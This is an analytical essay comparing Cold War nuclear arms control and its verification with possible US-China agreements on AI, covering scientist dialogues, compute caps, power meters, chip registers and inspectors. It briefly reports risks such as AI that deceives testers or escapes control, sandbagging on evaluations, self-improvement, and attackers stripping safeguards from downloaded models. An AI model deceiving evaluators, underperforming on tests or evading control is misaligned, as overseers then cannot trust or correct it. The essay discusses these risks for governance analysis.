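Von Hippel thinks the stations had a bigger political effect than the Soviet halt in testing, because they showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil even before it signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He helped to organise the project, so he may overrate it. The House of Representatives also voted for a one-year joint halt if the Soviet Union accepted inspections, but the United States went on testing until September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The stations' technical contribution was also smaller than it might seem, because an American-Norwegian array had already picked up a 500-ton chemical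 explosion at the Soviet site from 4,000 kilometres away in 1979, during an earthquake in the Pacific.

A second demonstration achieved less. American officials argued that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one at sea. In July 1989, off Yalta, American scientists detected radiation from a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser, and Soviet scientists did the same from a passing helicopter. This weakened the objection, but the American government still did not want a limit, and START did not cover these missiles.

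### The charge of serving Moscow

The founders of Pugwash expected people to call it a communist front. Russell kept it apart from the communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers. In its third year the organisers broke with Eaton, who had paid for the first conferences, because many Americans considered him pro-Soviet. This did not satisfy conservatives. Early in Reagan's presidency, *The Pugwash Connection*, which is available on the activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, called the conferences one of the "cleverest fountainheads of disarmament propaganda" and said that pressure for disarmament was meant to stop the United States from catching up with Soviet weapons. Academic critics have put it more mildly, describing scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

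The charge has some basis. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1980) said it had tried to influence decisions at the highest political level on certain issues. It said perhaps its most important recent initiative was on the modernisation of nuclear forces in Europe. At the time, Moscow was campaigning against NATO's plan to deploy new American missiles there. According to Kraft and colleagues, Soviet attempts to steer Western debates about peace are well documented, but their effect on policy is unclear.

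On missile defence, though, American scientists did the persuading, and the Soviet government accepted a limit that Laird's Pentagon also wanted for its own reasons. The Soviet Union could not have gained influence through private meetings without exposing its official delegates to foreign arguments.

The historian John Krige has claimed that intelligence gathering played a role in the scientific exchanges under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials now recommend AI safety talks with China for a similar reason, because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Since this argument is public, Chinese officials may take it into account when choosing their delegates.

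### The AI dialogues and what they have produced

The nearest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two of its founders, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The others are Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine Noema, compared IDAIS with Pugwash, although Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, had just hosted one of the IDAIS meetings.

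| Meeting | Main subject | What the participants proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | The need for joint action | More research on AI safety and international coordination |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
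| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives or escapes control | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Attacks by criminals and terrorists using AI | Testing before release, controls on access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

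These proposals have become more practical. The Venice participants mostly asked governments to build new institutions, as AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) summarises. The London participants gave governments and companies a list of actions, published in full in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expect people with very limited resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They want governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger tests and delay a release, and to write these into a legal compact. They also ask the leading AI countries to share warnings about attacks, and assign the United States and China a particular responsibility.

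The two texts differ at one point, where the English version has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake and the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is harmless here, but negotiators would have to catch such slips in an agreement.

Research institutes run narrower talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the dialogue helped to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and has since led to a Brookings report on the AI risks posed by non-state actors. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial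 talks may have contributed to that statement, but both governments already had strong reasons to make it.

Chinese and Western scientists also sign technical papers together. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on an OECD website. The signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* include Yao, several American specialists, and a biosecurity researcher at Tianjin University. These papers show that the scientists largely agree about the dangers, as physicists did in 1957.

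### Access, secrecy and something to pass on

The Chinese participants seem about as close to their government as Artsimovich and Millionshchikov were to theirs. Xi answered a letter from Yao in June 2024. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who went to Venice, has led an expert committee that advises Beijing on governing AI. But none of them is publicly known to have Velikhov's regular access to the leader, or his confidence to act first and tell the leader afterward. The best-known Western participants are university scientists, and two of the most prominent, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, work in Canada. Pugwash drew on Americans who had run government weapons research, whereas the people who lead the development of the most advanced American AI are company employees.

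Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, warns that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists in government programmes were, and that this could distort their advice. Governments and experts also have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before an international session on AI governance in 2026, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

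Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI researchers than it was for the physicists. Nuclear designs were secret, but the argument against missile defence did not depend on them. Velikhov's group worked from rough calculations and descriptions in American magazines such as Aviation Week. An AI researcher who wants to warn a foreign colleague that a safeguard fails may have learned this from an employer's unreleased model. Even rivals in the same country find such information hard to share. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 but only came close to a further agreement in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy is less of an obstacle with Chinese companies that publish their model weights, since anyone can test those models. One evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological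 weapons less reliably than American models did.

Political quarrels interrupted contact in the Cold War too. The Federation of American Scientists was taking part in a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of Sakharov, but it accepted Velikhov's invitation and went. AI researchers start with much closer ties, since Yao taught for years at American universities and Zhang was an executive at Microsoft. But American law now restricts contact. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if the government links them to China's military. According to *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026 because of American sanctions, and Chinese scientific bodies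 then snubbed the conference. None of the five IDAIS meetings has taken place in the United States.

Artsimovich could bring his government the argument that warheads were cheap and interceptors costly. Any Soviet physicist could check it, and it led to a limit that a treaty could contain. A Chinese scientist who got half an hour with Xi to warn about losing control of AI would have no such argument yet. Scientists who fear that outcome agree that the danger is serious, but not on how to measure it, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing the risk as a research subject. The Beijing red line against AI improving itself without human approval comes closest to a rule, but approval is easy to give, and the red line does not settle how much improvement is too much.

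The scientists' argument about criminals and terrorists carries over more easily. If a badly guarded model from either country can help somebody attack a hospital in the other, each country gains from the other's safeguards. This is closer to the case for keeping nuclear weapons from other states than to the case for limiting missile defences. It would also require something of China, because the London signatories most want delays for powerful models with public weights, which nobody can recall after release. Yao and Zhang signed even though Chinese companies would bear much of the burden, and Tsinghua published the text.

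It is too early to say whether private contacts on AI have influenced Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China has begun to take AI risks more seriously, since an official advisory committee published a frank assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models. The committee's members may have learned of these weaknesses from foreign colleagues, or simply from testing the models.

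## Can limits on AI be checked as missile limits were?

American scientists took seismometers to Kazakhstan in 1986 because Washington and Moscow had argued for almost thirty years about how to check a ban on underground nuclear tests. Because of such doubts about checking, the superpowers' treaties mostly limited things that each side could watch from a distance. The one large exception was the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke. Governments that wanted to limit AI would have similar doubts, because a computer doing forbidden work looks much like one doing permitted work.

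### Why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect because the wind carried radioactive dust across borders. An American aircraft had collected dust from the first Soviet bomb in September 1949, a few days after the test. Underground explosions released little or no dust, and the seismographs of the time could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

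The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections. Washington first asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory but had lowered its request to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would spy, offered three. He told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into three because he believed Washington would accept it, and that he had looked foolish when it did not.

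In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It provides for no inspections and does not mention verification, because each country could rely on its own instruments. The United States launched its first two Vela satellites, which could detect nuclear explosions in space, a week after the treaty took effect that October. Both superpowers went on testing underground, and each exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it. The ban ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the development of their weapons.

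### How satellites checked the missile limits

In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a spy satellite for the first time. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights. In 1967 President Johnson told an audience in Nashville that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the space programme, because he now knew how many missiles the enemy had.

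Satellites could check missile silos because digging one takes months and leaves a large hole in a fixed place. Submarines are hard to find at sea, but the Soviet Union built them in a few shipyards where satellites could count the hulls. The 1972 agreements limited silos and submarines and left the checking to "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors that a country can use without entering its rival's territory. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The agreements do not mention satellites, and the United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic spy satellites until 1978.

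Analysts still had to interpret the pictures. In 1973 the Americans saw the Soviet Union digging what looked like new missile silos, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. They raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up to discuss compliance. The Soviet delegation said the holes were for underground launch-control centres, and the Americans came to agree as more evidence arrived. The Soviet side complained about shelters the Americans had put over their silos during construction work, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

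Satellites could not count warheads, so the SALT II negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type would count towards the MIRV ceiling, whatever it held. Moscow accepted that some silos with single-warhead missiles would also count, because from above they looked the same as silos for MIRVed missiles.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory, and the ABM Treaty did not allow new early-warning radars in such a position. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen visit the site, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Satellites had detected the radar,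 but the dispute over it lasted six years and ended only under a different Soviet leader.

### The treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought them unreliable, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it could tolerate a treaty it could not check.

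From 1973 the Soviet Union developed biological weapons through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and drug factories. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible for years. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

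The lack of inspections also misled the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the United States was secretly running a programme of its own, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and might expose its drug companies' trade secrets. Inspections of AI companies might expose comparable secrets.

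### A ban on AI-made bioweapons

Amodei thinks a bioweapons ban would be the easiest agreement to reach with China, but by the standard of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, it would be one of the hardest to check.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, already bans making biological weapons, with or without AI. A new agreement would therefore mainly add duties for companies, such as testing models for dangerous knowledge and blocking dangerous requests. Each government could check part of this without the other's permission. American officials can download and test Chinese models with public weights, and Chinese officials can test any American model they can access.

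Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tests of public products miss any model that its owner keeps private. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a weapons scientist asking a finished model for advice might need only a few chips. A government that wanted to cheat could therefore hide its work at least as easily as the Soviet Union did.

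Nixon's reasoning from 1969 softens this objection, since neither the United States nor China needs biological weapons to deter the other. If both mainly want to keep such weapons from terrorists, each has its own reasons to control its companies, and a promise to do so is useful even without inspectors. But the promise gives no protection against a government that has decided to build the weapons.

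### A limit on what models can do

Under a capability threshold, a company would have to add safeguards or hold a model back once the model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The superpowers set a threshold for nuclear testing in 1974, when Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

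American analysts had to estimate the size of each Soviet explosion from its tremor. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet site carries tremors better than the rock in Nevada, which makes explosions there look larger than they are. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

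Both sides in that dispute agreed on what a kiloton was, but AI has no equivalent unit. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about a model's test score may not capture the harm that governments want to prevent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes "sandbagging", or deliberately performing poorly on a test, among the open-ended problems of evaluating models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) avoids the difficulty by using compute as a stand-in. Its ideal rule would restrict dangerous development directly, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss such a rule in detail.

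Governments would also need people to run the tests. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main American testing body at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no such specialised body and divides the work among several agencies. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could eventually give the two governments the common scale they would need to argue usefully about a limit.

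### The size of a training run

A cap on compute is the closest AI equivalent of the SALT limits, because chips and buildings are physical objects. A larger violation would be easier to see, as a rough calculation can show.

Suppose a company trains a model over 90 days using 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Its chips must together sustain about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly 40 per cent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the company needs about 160,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 225 megawatts, roughly what 185,000 American homes use on average.

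A site of this size has large buildings, cooling equipment and its own connection to the grid, so satellites could find it about as easily as they found silos. But the result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| The run takes 180 days | 80,000 | 113 MW |
| Chips are four times as fast and draw twice the power | 40,000 | 113 MW |
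| Better methods cut the operations needed to a tenth | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| The company divides the original run among ten equal sites | 16,000 at each | 23 MW at each |

A 23-megawatt site is an ordinary data centre. Harack and colleagues assume that companies will learn to train across several sites with little loss of efficiency, so they want rules to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues add that better chips and methods will make any fixed limit easier to break each year. They doubt a cap could hold indefinitely, but think it could buy time to study the newest models and prepare defences. The Interim Agreement lasted only five years, and an AI cap might need revising every few months.

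Counting sites would also reveal little about what happens inside them, a point the commentator in The New Indian Express made against Amodei. A silo had one use, but the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and both uses draw a lot of power.

An instrument on the site could check limits on AI better than a satellite. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a power meter outside the operator's control could usually tell a large training run from ordinary service to customers, but it does not test the method on a real data centre. The host country would have to let someone install the meter, which goes further than anything Moscow accepted in 1972.

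Governments could apply the SALT II counting rule to AI by treating every site above a certain size as a training site. They would then need to count only buildings and chips. But a cap on these sites would also restrict companies that only wanted to serve more customers, and the SALT II rule had no comparable drawback.

### A 60-day wait

If Amodei's speed limit became law with its shortest proposed wait, 60 days, and followed the rules Anthropic has set for itself, the company described above would not have to switch anything off. It could serve customers with the new model, use it for safety research, and keep developing the next model with help from older ones. It would break the rule only if it used the new model to work on making its successor more capable.

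Suppose the company cheats by using 10,000 copies of the new model for that work, and each copy occupies a whole chip, which is probably an overestimate. The copies would take up about 6 per cent of the site's chips and 14 megawatts. Over 60 days they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 4 per cent of the original training run. No satellite could detect this. The power meter would probably not detect it either, because it distinguishes training from serving, and a model writing code for its owner uses chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer.

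Governments could choose a cruder rule, as the test ban negotiators did, and forbid any large training run for 60 days after the last one. A meter could help check compliance. But the rule would also stop training that relied only on people and older models, which Amodei wants to allow. It would still not cover research that the new model did during the wait, which developers could use as soon as the 60 days ended.

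Anthropic's own 14-day wait has the same weakness. Amodei has said that the company may lengthen it and that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that there is no public record of which jobs use the new model, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The blogger believes that Anthropic delayed its next training run, because its share prospectus also reports a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk may reassure American investors, but it would mean much less to the Chinese government.

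### Lists, registers and records

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, a 2024 paper, sorts ten ways of checking by whether they need the suspected country's permission or special rules for hardware. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six layers that could each provide evidence without the others: features inside chips, devices on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their scheme uses satellite pictures, the main means of checking the 1972 agreements, only as a supplement.

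Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so a narrower agreement might take less time. Both reports rely heavily on expert judgement about equipment that does not yet exist. Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within a year.

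Each government could declare its large AI data centres, the chips in them and what those chips were doing. The list alone would not prove compliance, but the other side could compare it with satellite pictures and intelligence reports, and a large site missing from it would be evidence of cheating. Governments may worry that an enemy would use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. The United States and China have no such exchange for AI. They could start one without new technology, so any delay would have political causes.

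A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Inspectors could then count the chips at a site, and if several thousand were missing, that would suggest an undeclared site elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider a register helpful but not essential. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments start by improving how they track chips and the machines that make them, alone or with partners. Registering new chips would be easier than finding all those already sold. China would also have to register the chips it makes itself.

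**On-chip records.** A chip could keep a log of its work, signed so that its owner could not forge it. Many AI chips already have a related feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial of it by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The developer can keep its model secret while the tester keeps its questions secret. The questions are kept secret because a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and because a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them.

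Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be rash to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Each country would also have reason to distrust chips made by the other, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New on-chip features would take several years to design, produce and install in enough data centres to matter.

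*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device outside the chips that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code that matches the original data without revealing it. If questions arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work produced the same fingerprints. Harack and colleagues propose running this comparison in a data centre that both countries had inspected and neither controlled. The fingerprinting design is only schematic, and it would not find undeclared sites.

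They think simple devices might take only months to design and install. The company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its devices and publish the results, including the failures. Both firms have a commercial interest in the idea. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round such devices until researchers have made much more progress, so a successful trial on one rack would be an early step.

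### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed for 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed outside one in Utah. They could check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not move freely inside the factory. AI inspectors could similarly count chips, look for tampering with meters and interview staff. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the tools of international nuclear inspectors as a possible guide.

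An inspector at the gate of an AI data centre would have a harder job than one at a missile plant, because a finished model leaves the building as data. Inspectors allowed inside would remember what they saw, so Harack prefers tests run by code that both sides have read. No country has let a rival's inspectors into its AI data centres. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up checks that rely on people fairly quickly, but would not base an agreement on those checks alone.

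Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they have the best chance of noticing whether it keeps to a waiting period. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, it concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. In September a commentator in The New Indian Express had written that a limit on self-improvement would need a speedometer that nobody had built. METR's figure is a first, very rough measurement of that speed, though Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

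The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. The commentator in The New Indian Express objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators, contracts with them and keeps a narrow power to remove material from their reports. He also repeats the investor David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

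These weaknesses would matter more between rival governments. The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the other side, but METR does not work for China. Beijing would have to trust an American report on an American company or send its own inspectors, which Washington would be unlikely to allow. China would have to change its own practice too. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company during development. Official Chinese guidance names self-improvement and models that deceive their testers as risks, so the two countries would at least be looking for some of the same dangers.

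**Whistleblowers.** Defectors revealed more about Soviet biological weapons than satellites did. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are ready to use now because they need no complex technology. They also think these programmes could expose any kind of violation, such as an undeclared site or a breached waiting period. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on 160,000 chips would need a large staff, but a few engineers could use a new model to help develop its successor.

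An employee would also need a safe way to report a violation, and protection from a government that might want it kept quiet. Pasechnik worked in the Soviet programme for about fifteen years before he defected. A report made years after a company broke a 60-day wait could still cause trouble for the company or government responsible, but by then the company would have trained its next model.

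## Does AI's civilian use make arms control impossible?

AI data centres mostly do ordinary civilian work, such as software development, customer service and medical research, whereas missile silos had no civilian use. Some critics therefore think that governments could not sensibly limit AI by treaty, even if they could check every chip, because limiting the dangerous work would also limit everything else.

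### A legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. Michaela Dodge studies arms control there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They accuse both Washington and Beijing of making a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity that go into it. The charge fits Washington poorly, since they also describe its 2025 plan as an attempt to win a race.

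Their example is a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign (emails that trick people into giving up passwords) at noon and helps design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation one of them had with Claude.

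AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate in the search for software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. A company that wants to repair its software and a spy agency that wants to break into it need the same search, and differ only in what they do with the results. A treaty that banned such searches would also leave flaws in the software that hospitals use.

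A cap on computing could also damage a country's economy without reducing its military work. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, of which its armed forces and weapons laboratories use 50,000, and a treaty requires it to give up a fifth of the total. The government could take all 200,000 from civilian companies and keep every military chip. A one-fifth cut in missiles, by contrast, removes a fifth of the missiles. SALT also promised to save both governments money, whereas a cap on chips would cost them growth and tax revenue. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

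Private ownership of AI models also makes a bargain harder. Nixon could trade away most of Safeguard because the government owned it, but to trade away a model, an American president would need legal power over the company that built it. Dodge and Hochberg expect the resulting law to bind only the American side, because American courts would enforce it and the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members could ignore it.

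Nobody can enforce a later limit on a model whose weights are already public. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud service, Tencent and Huawei added it to their products within days or weeks. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby contrasts this with a recent cyberattack in Mexico. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT, so Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off. Nobody could have cut them off from a downloaded model, and they could also have removed its safeguards. Uranium is easier to retrieve. In 1994, American teams packed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee.

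### The bargain of 1968

Nuclear technology also had civilian uses. Dodge and Hochberg call one attempt to manage them, Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, a discouraging precedent. They say some of the technology and trained people it spread ended up in weapons programmes, and conclude that such schemes "diffuse" a technology without constraining it.

India's nuclear program is evidence that civilian use can undermine arms control. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. But the suppliers had little power to inspect what India did with them, and India had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required international inspections.

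The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty counts the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that can help them with it promise to do so. The nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the other members have complained ever since that those states have done too little.

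The treaty requires only that inspectors can account for a country's uranium. It does not limit how much uranium the country may own or how many reactors it may build. Governments can therefore count something without capping it, an option that Dodge and Hochberg leave out.

### How inspectors account for uranium

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further processing.

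The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 40,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, receives 300,000 and ships 310,000, so it should have 30,000 left. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some, test samples and find 29,900. The missing 100 kilograms contain 4 kilograms of uranium-235, which is far below the 75-kilogram threshold and could easily be measurement error. If 2,000 kilograms were missing, they would contain 80 kilograms of uranium-235, and the factory would have to explain the difference.

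The method works less well at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also use cameras and seals. Accounting also covers only what a country declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection, and the IAEA learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

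Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American alliances also made many countries less likely to want a bomb. But civilian trade sometimes helped. In the mid-1970s, Washington threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors, and Seoul ratified the treaty and gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. South Korea's dependence on foreign reactors gave Washington leverage, which is evidence against the claim that sharing a dual-use technology only spreads it.

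Private ownership did not prevent this system either. Private companies run most American reactors and many in Japan, and they keep records and admit inspectors because their governments require it. But governments invented nuclear technology in secret and then licensed companies to use it. With AI, they would be imposing rules on an industry that companies had already built.

### Could chips play the part of enriched uranium?

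Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in three useful ways: few companies can make them, they can be counted, and nobody can train a frontier model without a great many of them. Chris McGuire, Mallaby's guest on the podcast, worked on chip controls in the Biden White House and, before that, on nuclear arms control with Russia. He says five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, produce the vast majority of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment.

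Dodge and Hochberg reject inspections and ceilings on computing, but they also want strict controls on exports of chips, chipmaking tools and remote access to both. To enforce such controls, a government must know where the chips go, which is much of what an inspector would want to know. They could answer that a country can police its own exports alone but needs China's consent for inspections there. That is a fair objection to relying on inspectors, but in making it they would accept that governments can track chips.

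The first difference is that AI chips go out of date faster than enriched uranium. Uranium enriched in the 1960s could still go into a bomb, while companies replace AI chips after a few years. This helps inspectors, because a register that began with new chips would cover most of the important ones within about five years. But inspectors would also have to keep revising their definition of an advanced chip.

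Rising efficiency is a more serious problem, and Baker and colleagues expect it to erode any fixed limit on computing. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed fairly little. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years. An equivalent fall for uranium would cut the amount needed from 25 kilograms to about 300 grams. McGuire worries that a small model on a home computer could eventually do the things that governments fear most. A register of large data centres would not help then, though it could still delay the first such model.

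Civilian nuclear technology and AI differ most in commercial value. Enriching fuel for the world's reactors brings in around $10 billion a year, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Companies and governments would therefore lose more by accepting strict rules on chips than on enrichment, and smugglers would earn more by breaking them. But countries would also accept more conditions in exchange for chips because they are so valuable.

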